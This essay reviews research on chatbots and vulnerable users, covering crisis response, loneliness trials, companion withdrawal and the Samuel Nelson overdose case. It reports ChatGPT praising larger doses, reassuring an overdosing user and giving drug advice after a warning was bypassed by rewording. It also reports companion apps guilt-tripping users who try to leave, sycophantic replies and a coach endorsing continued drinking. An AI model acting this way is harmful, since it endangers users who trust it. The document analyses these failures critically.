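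A user is in immediate danger if they intend to act soon, have the means at hand or have already hurt themselves. They need a person who can reach them or send help, regardless of what they would have preferred when calmer. As in Sam's case, the assistant should direct them to emergency services or a crisis line, which Americans can reach by calling or texting 988. It should also ask them to move away from anything they could use and to get someone to stay with them. The assistant should give these steps one at a time and in plain words, because a long list is hard to follow in that state.

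Companies could make that step easier with a "warm handoff", in which the assistant connects the user directly to a human counsellor. Zuromski and colleagues report that some companies already let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat, but that nobody has published how many young people use this option. Companies would also need a plan for when no counsellor is free.

Many users will fall somewhere between coping and immediate danger, where chatbots are worst at judging risk. Besides asking about suicide, the assistant should find out whether the person is thinking of acting on the thoughts, and when. It should consider the whole conversation, since a user may reveal a loss in one message and a plan an hour later. Someone who is coping at first may be in danger two hours later, so the assistant may need to ask again.

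## Whether chatbots replace human contact and what happens when they are removed

People who feel understood by a chatbot may put off talking to anyone else. If that happens to Sam, accepting his reliance harms him gradually, and he may never notice. To test for this, some researchers give people a chatbot and follow their social lives, while others take AI away from people who already use it. The second approach also gives a first idea of what happens when a company changes or closes a product that users rely on.

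### Taking AI away for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group served as the control, since its members had also agreed to give up AI but could use it for almost the whole two weeks.

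Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went 14 days without AI than in the one-day group. This effect is small. A person picked at random from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one picked from the one-day group about 53% of the time. People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change detectably.

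When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change, 41.5% an improvement, and 8.8% a decline or a mixed result. A few people (7.7%) said they had turned to others instead of an AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes.

The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, at 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. It is unclear why it lasted. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared show no significant difference from the control group.

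Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good. More people dropped out of the one-day group (25.7%) than the 14-day group (14.1%), perhaps because the longer break paid much more. The results were similar after adjusting for this difference in dropout, but the effect is so small that a modest bias could account for much of it.

Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show that removing an assistant is safe for someone who uses it to avoid harm. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most attached users. It also didn't measure drinking, drug use or self-harm. The average could improve even if a few people did badly. If 99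 people in 100 became 0.12 standard deviations less lonely and the other became 2 standard deviations lonelier, average loneliness would still fall by about 0.10 standard deviations.

The best argument for sending users away was that they may look harder for other help once the assistant is gone. Zhao and colleagues' trial gives this some support, since people saw more of each other without AI. But with the numbers used earlier for Ruth, including a 20% chance that she joins a support group while the chats continue, cutting her off does better only if that chance rises above 64%. A small increase in everyday contact gives little reason to expect such a large rise.

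### Giving people a chatbot

Experiments often find that chatbots make people less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews several that used AI companions, which are chatbots built for a continuing emotional relationship. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. People who used one daily for a week got some relief each time, but the relief didn't accumulate. That may be enough for Ruth, who needs to get through one evening at a time.

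Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), writing in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, had some participants text a chatbot every day and others text a randomly chosen peer. Texting the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the people with a human partner first met them briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both differences could have favored the human partner. But friends also meet in person and remember past conversations, so the comparison is still informative about friendship, though less so about Sam's choices at midnight, when nobody has agreed to text him.

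Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their interactions with family and friends, but the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, so that perception may not have caused the difference.

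This result doesn't contradict the trial by Zhao and colleagues. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.10 would be very hard to detect. Ten minutes a day is also little exposure for people who had no established habit of using a companion.

A chatbot's style can also affect how satisfied people are with human contact. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever the user thought, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In their longest experiment, which had 1,364 participants, those given a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic chatbot's users were less satisfied with their real social interactions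 than the neutral one's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

A shorter experiment by the same researchers suggests how a chatbot could delay a conversation with a friend. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and the researchers measured expectations rather than whether the later conversation took place. Feeling that she has talked enough is fine for Ruth if the problem was a bad day at work, but if Sam feels that way about self-harm, he has one less reason to tell anybody.

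An assistant can therefore accept Ruth's reliance without agreeing with everything she says. But users may prefer an assistant that always agrees. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training an assistant mainly on such preferences would probably make it more sycophantic.

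### A month of personal conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit equally from AI support if they would have preferred a person. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation.

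People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation better than those who talked to a stranger. People who got the AI when they had wanted a human were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a stranger, but did not find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. Another AI model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference probably came from what participants wanted. Since Sam and Ruth chose to write to an assistant, they resemble the group that liked AI support best. A lonely person who uses a chatbot only because nobody else is awake may get less from it.

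People became more willing to choose the kind of partner they had talked to. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. People who had talked to a stranger also found them much less judgemental than they had expected. This is encouraging for steering users towards people, because fear of judgement is one of the main reasons people give for confiding in chatbots, and a single conversation reduced it. However, people who had chosen a human got less emotional support from the stranger than they had expected, so Sam would need someone who listens well.

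Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences from a 28-day trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

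| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI: before | Would choose AI: after | Would choose a human: before | Would choose a human: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group hardly changed, so the shift seems to come from talking about personal matters and not just from using ChatGPT. After a month of personal conversations, many more people said they would still choose a human than an AI. These are stated preferences, and the study did not check whether participants confided in their friends less.

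Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported on loneliness in the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Because everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, the trial can't show how a month with a chatbot compares with a month without one.

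In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, people to whom ChatGPT offered support resources more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards and less likely to prefer a human. The referrals probably didn't cause this shift, since ChatGPT would have offered them more often to people who shared more problems, and sharing problems was associated with the same shift. But the trial gives no sign that mentioning resources is enough to keep people turning to each other, which should worry companies that rely on referrals. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI encourage users in emotional conversations to contact other people as well, but the trial didn't test this.

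*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, argues that people often come to rely on AI for support without planning to. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it, and gets a kind reply. The essay proposes that an assistant tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, and that regulators limit how much it remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. The notice would do little for Sam, who knows why he is writing, and he might take it as a hint to stop. The memory limit could make him explain his self-harm from the beginning every time. Both proposals make more sense for people who have drifted into relying on AI than for people who use it to avoid something worse.

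### A year with a companion

Three or four weeks may be too short to see friendships weaken. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak, with standardised coefficients between 0.14 and 0.17.

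The researchers interpret this as evidence that companions displace human contact, but it could equally mean that people who lose touch with their friends spend more time on Character.AI. They measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. Chatbot use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later, after controlling for original well-being and current use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website.

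The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because a chatbot can make someone less lonely within minutes even if a habit of using it reduces human contact over months. Experiments that give people a chatbot mostly measure the first effect. Zhao and colleagues measured something closer to the second, in people who already had the habit. Removing AI reduced loneliness more among those who had been using ChatGPT for longer, which fits the idea that habits take time to form, though time spent on it each day made no difference. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces, since it compares well with watching videos alone but poorly with a peer who writes every day.

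None of these studies recruited people because they used AI in place of drinking, drugs or self-harm. Chatting instead of drinking most plausibly still helps Ruth, but she may lose some contact with friends unless she makes an effort to keep it up. Any such loss belongs in *c*, the assistant's own harms in the earlier formula. The average effects found so far are small, so they would seldom outweigh the benefit of avoiding an evening of heavy drinking, although they could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

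### When a company changes the product

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people agreed to stop, were paid and knew they could start again. Companies have taken features and models away from users who were much less willing. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, which let people have sexual conversations with their companion. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found especially warm, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After complaints, it restored the model for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

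De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. Both events provoked negative posts, but the reaction to the Replika change looked more like bereavement, with more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health, and more complaints that the companion's personality had disappeared. Users of either product who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back.

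Replika users also told the researchers that they expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet. They felt closer to it than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to anyone they knew. So most people would probably lose less if a general assistant changed than if a companion did. Sam may be an exception, because he has told the assistant something that no person knows.

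Grief is bad in itself, and companies should not dismiss it because the thing lost is software. But it is different from relapse or injury. Unhappy users are more likely to post after an update, so the posts don't show how common distress was. Language suggesting poor mental health isn't a diagnosis, and predictions about mourning may turn out wrong. The research did not measure how many people hurt themselves, drank more or needed hospital care after either change. The numbers could be zero or substantial, and Reddit posts may not reveal them, since someone who has started drinking again may not want to write about it there.

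Neither change took away the whole service, since Replika users still had a companion and ChatGPT users had GPT-5. Character.AI's bankruptcy raised the possibility of a complete shutdown. Futurism reported it in October 2026, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company said, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that a buyer had won the platform at auction and the service would keep running, subject to court approval. So we can't yet learn from the bankruptcy how people cope when a companion disappears.

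Another risk of confiding in a product is that the company may sell users' data. Character.AI said that adult users' data would go to the buyer, but under-18s' accounts and data would not. TechSpot had reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. If Sam had confided in a Character.AI companion, the record of his self-harm could now be going to the buyer.

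Sometimes a company has good reason to withdraw a model that people love. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recounts the testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told him that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. Keeping such a model available because users would miss it would put their attachment ahead of their safety.

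### People who want to stop

Some people decide for themselves that they use chatbots too much. Some join Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a fellowship modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous whose members help each other stop using technology compulsively. *Rise of the 12-step program for AI addiction* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the group began nine years earlier with people who struggled with the internet, games and social media, and that one member calls the recent arrival of chatbot users a "new AI wave".

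Nobody has published the size of that wave. K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a *Wired* article, says the fellowship holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, but those are for every kind of technology addiction. It describes a Swedish member who used Claude throughout her eight-hour working day and then talked to ChatGPT for several more hours. She cancelled plans with friends, stopped going to the gym, and slept and ate badly. She sought medical help but got none, because AI addiction isn't an officially recognised disorder.

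*Recovering from AI Addiction*, a page by the fellowship Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, says that members felt distracted, anxious and irritable when they weren't using AI, and that they had come to depend on it to manage their emotions. These members already call themselves addicts, so their accounts can't show how often heavy users feel this way. The page also compares technology addiction to heroin addiction and cites research on Alcoholics Anonymous as support for its method. That research is a reason to try a group, but it doesn't show that groups help people addicted to chatbots.

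Each member decides which uses of AI cause trouble and abstains from those, so some stop using chatbots altogether while others keep them for work. The fellowship also encourages members to phone each other every day, which replaces a chatbot with human contact. Choosing which uses to give up would suit Ruth if her chats began to crowd out sleep and friends. She could give up the chats at lunchtime and in bed but keep the ones at the hour when she used to start drinking. Before she gave up those too, she and her group would need a plan for that hour.

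Michigan Public (2026) describes a peer group whose members had spent hours in conversations with chatbots that kept affirming them. One man had believed he was talking to a digital god. Coleman reports that the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that runs such groups, was founded by a man who had experienced delusions involving AI himself. The case for accepting reliance does not apply when an assistant is feeding a user's delusion, because continuing the conversation on the same terms is part of the harm.

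Product design can also make it harder to stop using a chatbot. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research suggesting that chatbots foster addiction partly because they grant almost any request instantly. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. Some companions made users feel guilty for neglecting them, and one wrote that it had grabbed the user's wrist. In an experiment, such tactics made people stay longer. Whether or not a company accepts reliance, its assistant should let Ruth say goodnight without pressuring her to stay.

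### Notice, gradual change and having a backup

Because there is little evidence on withdrawal, advice to companies has to rest partly on common sense. Giving notice takes little effort and lets people prepare. A useful notice would include what is changing and when, how to save old conversations, and other sources of support. Two weeks is enough time to copy out a safety plan, but getting a first appointment with a therapist often takes longer. If a model is encouraging self-harm, the company should withdraw it at once, explain why, and give users something safer to talk to the same night.

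Gradual change is harder to get right, and the research on tapering opioid medicines can't be applied to chatbots. In late 2025, before Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It did this for all under-18s at once, so there was no comparison group to show whether the taper helped. With a daily limit, Sam's time could also run out during his worst hour.

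A period of overlap seems better. If users can reach both the old and new versions for a few months, Sam can find out on an ordinary evening whether he still feels listened to with the new one, and go back if he doesn't. Companies could also move users over in a random order, so that researchers could compare people who had lost the old version with similar people who still had it. This would be the first good evidence on whether such losses cause harm as well as grief, but the company would have to watch for serious problems and stop if it found them.

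Even a careful company can go bankrupt, raise its prices or suffer an outage, so an assistant has a reason to steer Ruth toward other support while the chats are still working. In the earlier example, joining a support group spared her an extra 28 units of harm a month while she had the assistant. If the assistant disappeared, the group would spare her 56 units, and without the group she would be back to eight evenings of heavy drinking. The assistant can tell her plainly that it may not always be available and that it would be good to have somewhere else to go on a bad evening.

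Sam's backup should include a person if he can find one he trusts. A second chatbot would be quicker to arrange and might get him through a night when the first one was down, but it would not check on him if he stopped writing.

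## Two chatbots that advised people who use drugs

Theo takes drugs at weekends with or without an assistant, so the quality of the advice matters most. ChatGPT gave a Californian student both good and bad advice for a year and a half before he died of an overdose. A British charity has helped build Drugbot, a much narrower chatbot for people who use drugs.

### What Samuel Nelson's chat logs show

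The fullest account of the student's conversations is the news site SFGATE's article *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), available in the AI Incident Database. It draws on logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, found on his computer.

In November 2023 Samuel Nelson, then 18, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a widely sold plant-based painkiller, would give him a strong high. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and could find little information online. ChatGPT refused to discuss substances and told him to ask a health professional. He wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

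He kept using ChatGPT for homework, computer problems and conversation, and kept asking it about drugs. He was anxious and depressed, and was using drugs heavily to cope. ChatGPT's answers became more specific over time. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely take a high dose of one drug with another, and ChatGPT said no. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it told him how to do it and how much to take.

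ChatGPT also began to encourage him. It wrote him a plan for taking cough syrup based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, and later offered a playlist to go with it. When he mentioned being stuck in a loop of asking it things, it told him to keep texting. When he said nearly ten hours later that he might take more next time, ChatGPT called this a smart conclusion and praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

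On 17 May 2025 a friend used Nelson's account to report that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose the night before. ChatGPT replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. But over the next ten hours it mixed warnings with tips, including how to lower his tolerance so that the drug would affect him more strongly. Nelson then reported blurred vision and asked ChatGPT not to discuss the medical dangers, because he didn't want to worry. It said that the drugs could be slowing his nervous system, but that what he felt was normal and probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, and that the worry was justified.

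That month Nelson told his mother about his drug and alcohol use. On 30 May they visited a clinic, which gave him a number to call for a psychiatric appointment. Shortly after midnight he asked ChatGPT whether a second drug would ease the nausea caused by one he had already taken. It warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take the second drug only if he had not had alcohol or another depressant (a drug that slows the nervous system). It then included a small amount of that drug in a list presented as his best move, and offered further help if he still felt sick in an hour. Nelson, who was 19, had been drinking, and his mother found him that afternoon, no longer breathing.

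We can't tell from the logs what Nelson would have done without ChatGPT. He was already using heavily, he ignored the condition about alcohol, and he may have taken something stronger than he said. But he was trying to avoid an overdose, and in its last reply ChatGPT gave him a reason to take another depressant when it should have told him not to.

### What his parents allege

Turner-Scott told SFGATE that she didn't have the energy to sue, but on 12 May 2026 she and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) summarises their 57-page complaint.

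In their complaint, Nelson's parents blame the change in ChatGPT's answers on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A screenshot from the month before shows ChatGPT still refusing to answer Nelson's questions about drugs. The parents allege that OpenAI's new rules instructed the model to inform people about drug use without trying to change their minds, and that Altman brought the launch forward, cutting months of safety testing to about a week. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded in June 2024 that Nelson had a severe substance use disorder, and that the model used this to tailor its drug advice when it should have sent him for help. By their count, Nelson's messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before he died.

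Some of the public claims go further than the logs. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the parents' lawyers, one of the lawyers says that ChatGPT did not give even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal. But SFGATE quotes a warning from ChatGPT that the mix was dangerous, and the complaint cites an earlier message that mixing sedatives is "how people stop breathing". The release also calls the final recommendation unprompted, but Nelson had raised the second drug himself. Whether ChatGPT gave warnings matters for preventing another death. If it had given none, OpenAI could simply add one, but ChatGPT did warn Nelson and then made a recommendation that undermined the warnings.

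OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. According to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company said it had since updated the version Nelson used and no longer offered it to the public. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that its current safeguards identify distress and guide people to real-world help. In the statements that SFGATE and CBS quote, OpenAI doesn't dispute the logs.

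The parents want damages, and they want OpenAI to make ChatGPT always refuse questions about illegal drugs and automatically end conversations during medical crises. They also want OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent parties certify it as safe. Tech Justice Law lists the case as active, but it last updated that entry on the day the parents sued. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's courts have brought together several lawsuits over GPT-4o in San Francisco, but it is unclear whether this case is one of them.

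### How safety information became encouragement

Nothing in the published logs suggests that Nelson talked to ChatGPT instead of using drugs. As with Theo, the conversations could help him only by making his drug use less dangerous. The emergency reply of 17 May might have done that. But ChatGPT had also become part of how he took drugs. He planned binges with it, texted it while he was high and reviewed the experience with it afterwards.

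ChatGPT's tendency to match Nelson's tone probably contributed. When he thanked it affectionately, it returned the affection and told him to stay safe. That is harmless in itself, and a harm reduction worker might be just as informal, but a chatbot that copies the user's mood lets the user decide how serious the conversation is. Someone planning a binge is often in high spirits, and someone who is frightened may ask for reassurance. ChatGPT went along with Nelson's high spirits and reassured him when he was frightened.

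Long conversations made this worse. A language model generates each reply from the text before it, so hours of cheerful planning make further cheerful planning more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The 17 May conversation fits that description, since its first reply was the best.

ChatGPT's memory could carry the same drift from one conversation to the next. By the time Nelson died, its saved memory about him was full. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o reviewed only a short stretch of recent text when it replied. If so, it could have retained his interest in drugs but lost its own earlier warnings.

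It is hard to say how much the new model, the growing memory, the longer chats and Nelson's practice at phrasing questions each mattered, because they overlapped. Researchers could separate their effects by putting his questions to the same model with its memory on and off, in short and long conversations. OpenAI is best placed to do this because that version has been withdrawn.

### Did the first refusal help?

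The refusal in 2023 protected Nelson from a wrong dose figure, which a chatbot of that time could easily have given him, but it did little else for him. He had volunteered that he was afraid of overdosing, which was a very good opening for safety advice, but the exchange ended after about 15 seconds.

ChatGPT could have declined to name an amount and still asked what else he was taking and whether anyone would be with him. It could have warned him that mixing drugs that slow breathing is a common way to die, and explained how to recognise an overdose. It could also have suggested a poison helpline, where a person would have answered his question, though he might have closed the tab anyway.

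ChatGPT was right to refuse to recommend an amount to Nelson, but it missed a chance by also refusing to talk about the risk. The published logs become alarming after it stopped refusing. According to the complaint, it was still refusing in April 2024 and Nelson kept asking, so the refusals had neither driven him away nor sent him to a doctor. We can't tell whether another year of refusals would have.

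### Drugbot's narrower job

Cranstoun, a British harm reduction charity, and Substancy, a digital health company, built Drugbot for people whom drug services often miss because of stigma, distance or opening hours. According to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and it doesn't offer medical detox guidance or recommend medication on its own. If a user's words suggest a risk of overdose, a wound or a first injection, it prompts them to seek human support.

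These triggers apply even when the user doesn't ask for help. Someone about to inject for the first time may think of it as a practical question, but this is one of the times when talking to an experienced person could matter most. Paige Hoe of Cranstoun calls Drugbot "the doorway, not the destination".

Its developers worked with harm reduction professionals in the summer of 2023, and at first allowed only professionals to use it. They released a public version that December with an anonymous feedback channel, and a moderator pinned it in Reddit's main drug forum. Users asked for easier access to local support, so the developers added a service finder. They also credit users with improving the chatbot's language and clarity.

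All this makes Drugbot a more careful product than the ChatGPT that Nelson used, but it doesn't show that Drugbot works. Filter's account comes largely from Cranstoun and gives no figures on whether users overdose less, or even whether they visit the services Drugbot suggests. A trial would be worthwhile because the narrow scope has drawbacks. Someone who already has ChatGPT open for homework may never look for a separate chatbot, and someone whose question Drugbot doesn't answer may go back to a general one.

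### Warm replies and dangerous mistakes

Filter describes a 2024 study in which Brenda Curtis, of the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues took questions about substance use from Reddit recovery forums and asked clinicians to rate AI-generated answers. The clinicians often found the answers warm, empathetic and of high quality, but the researchers also found wrong helpline numbers, inadequate responses to suicidal thoughts, and support for detoxing at home when medical supervision was essential. That last mistake can be fatal, because people who drink heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly.

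Filter doesn't report how many answers were dangerous, and today's models probably make fewer such errors. Tests should still look for rare fatal answers, because a high average rating can hide them. Curtis warns that when a chatbot sounds credible, people trust its errors too.

In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler failure. Glow is an AI skills coach, based on dialectical behaviour therapy, for people at risk from drug use and HIV. Its chain analysis agent asks what led up to a recent episode of drug use or craving, and its solution analysis agent suggests skills that might prevent the next one.

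The researchers recruited 28 people with experience of drug use or HIV risk and six staff members at a Los Angeles health organisation. Each participant chose a behaviour they had struggled with. A separate AI model then suggested remarks that could draw a harmful reply from Glow, and the participants worked these into a conversation with it.

| Part of Glow | Risky messages | Handled appropriately |
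|---|---|---|
| Chain analysis (what led to the episode) | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Solution analysis (skills to try) | 21 | 19 (90%) |

Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 73% (27 of 37 messages), but the two parts add up to 39 messages, which would make the rate 69%. In many of the failures, the chatbot endorsed the user's reasons for continuing. One person asked whether it was reasonable to keep drinking until they finally felt relaxed, and Glow replied that the thought "makes sense when you're feeling anxious". Another said that smoking nearly all day kept them functioning, and Glow told them that this made total sense.

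The researchers call this an "empathy trap". A therapist trained in this method would accept that the anxiety is real without accepting that more drinking is a good answer to it. The solution analysis agent did something similar when a user asked why they shouldn't continue if it took the edge off. The agent reminded them that, by their own account, the feelings had come back stronger once the numbness wore off.

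Remembering what a user has said can make a chatbot safer. Glow's better agent had a record of how drug use had harmed the person and used it to question the next episode. ChatGPT allegedly had a record of Nelson's disorder but kept helping him plan. The comparison is only suggestive, because Glow's two agents also had different tasks and instructions.

The study was small, and a single team member judged the replies under a clinician's supervision, with no standard definition of an appropriate reply. It excluded anyone who had injected drugs in the past six months or overdosed in the past year, so it provides little evidence about the people in most danger. It also did not measure whether Glow reduced drug use.

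### The case for refusing, and the case against

Some critics think general chatbots shouldn't advise people who use drugs at all. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE that there was "zero chance" of making them safe for such questions, because their training data contains so much false material from the internet. He would allow licensed health products that use only vetted information and don't answer when they lack it. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, accuses OpenAI of "knowing indifference". In PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, he argues that chatbots are worse than search engines because they write a plan for each individual and seem like a trusted companion. Researchers testing ChatGPT found that nearly half the time it volunteered follow-up information,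 such as playlists for a drug-fuelled party.

The best reason for a flat refusal is reliability. Nelson got around a warning by changing two words, and a rule with no exceptions is harder to get around. But SFGATE reports that OpenAI's rules already prohibited much of what ChatGPT told him, and a stricter rule would not have saved him if the model had failed to follow it too. The parents demand hard-coded refusals, which are meant to solve this by leaving less to the model's judgement.

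The parents' demand that ChatGPT end conversations during medical crises is harder to defend. When Nelson's friend wrote in on 17 May, the right response was to say that this was an emergency and get them to call for help. An automatic cut-off could have prevented that reply, but it would also have prevented the ten hours of drug questions that followed, so the parents have a point about what should happen next. Once someone has reported an overdose, an assistant should keep returning to medical help and not go back to discussing drugs as usual.

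Harm reduction workers start from the premise that people already ask chatbots about drugs. Hoe says that if someone feels safer asking a bot first, that is a chance to lead them to a person. Curtis also sees promise in tools that are cheap, anonymous and easy to reach, but wants clinical validation, clear limits, human involvement and continued checks before anyone relies on them.

People who use drugs also have reasons to be wary. Lana Durjava, of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs, told Filter that AI advice may be too general for a particular person, and that a chatbot can't feel responsible for the consequences. She wants human supervision, and a role for people who use drugs at every stage from planning to evaluation. Humans can't check every reply from a general chatbot that talks to millions of people, so its developers could do what she wants only in part, for example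 by having people who use drugs help write and review the advice.

### Reducing risk without taking part

These cases suggest a test with two conditions. A reply lowers the risk of a decision already made if:

1. it adds no drug, no larger amount and no further occasion to what the user has already done or firmly decided to do; and
2. someone who followed it would be in less danger than someone who got no reply, even if the user had left out something important.

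The final reply to Nelson fails both conditions. He had already taken one drug, but taking another was a new decision. The advice was also safe only if he had not been drinking, and ChatGPT said so without finding out whether he had. An easily missed caveat is poor protection for someone who is intoxicated at midnight. Praise for a larger dose fails the first condition, whatever it is called, and the playlist fails the second because it made drug use more attractive without making it safer.

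| Situation | Lowers the risk | Takes part |
|---|---|---|
| The user has taken something and feels ill | Asks what else they took and how they are breathing, and directs them to medical help | Suggests another drug for the symptoms |
| The user will take a drug tonight regardless | Advises against mixing, and suggests having a sober person there who knows the signs of overdose | Explains how to get a stronger effect |
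| The user plans to take more next time | Explains the added danger and asks what they want from it | Calls the plan sensible |
| The user asks not to hear about the dangers | Gives the essential warning calmly and briefly | Says that the symptoms are normal |

If someone can't be woken, has blue lips or is breathing slowly or irregularly, the assistant should first tell whoever is there to call emergency services immediately.

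It is hard to know whether a user has already decided to take a drug. When Nelson asked about combining two drugs in February 2025, he may have been certain to do it, or he may have been looking for permission. A harm reduction worker could reasonably object that if he was certain, a smaller amount was better than a larger one, and a rule against naming amounts gives up this benefit. That will sometimes be true, but users can easily learn to say they have already decided, and a specific amount can persuade someone who hasn't. An assistant that can't tell should prefer advice that helps in both cases, such as not mixing the drugs and not being alone. It can also advise taking less than planned without giving a figure.

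The user's goal matters too. Wang and colleagues counted it as a failure when Glow suggested mindful drinking, meaning drinking with more attention and control. For someone trying to stop, that suggestion adds an occasion to drink and fails the first condition. It might pass for someone who is going to drink tonight anyway, so an assistant should ask whether the user is trying to stop before suggesting it.

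A series of acceptable replies can still add up to a bad result. If Theo asks for safety advice every Friday, each answer might be fine on its own even as his drug use grows from four weekends to six. An assistant with a memory could notice this increase, which no single message would reveal. It should tell him what it has noticed, ask whether he wants to cut down and suggest a drug service. If he uses heroin or another opioid, it should also bring up treatment with methadone or buprenorphine.

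## How OpenAI and Anthropic write, train and test their rules

Samuel Nelson's case showed that a written rule doesn't protect users unless the company trains its model to follow it and checks that it does. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both published accounts of how they train and test their models to respond to users in distress. Most of their tests check for replies that encourage dependence or mishandle a crisis, so an assistant could score well and still drive Ruth away by steering her too hard.

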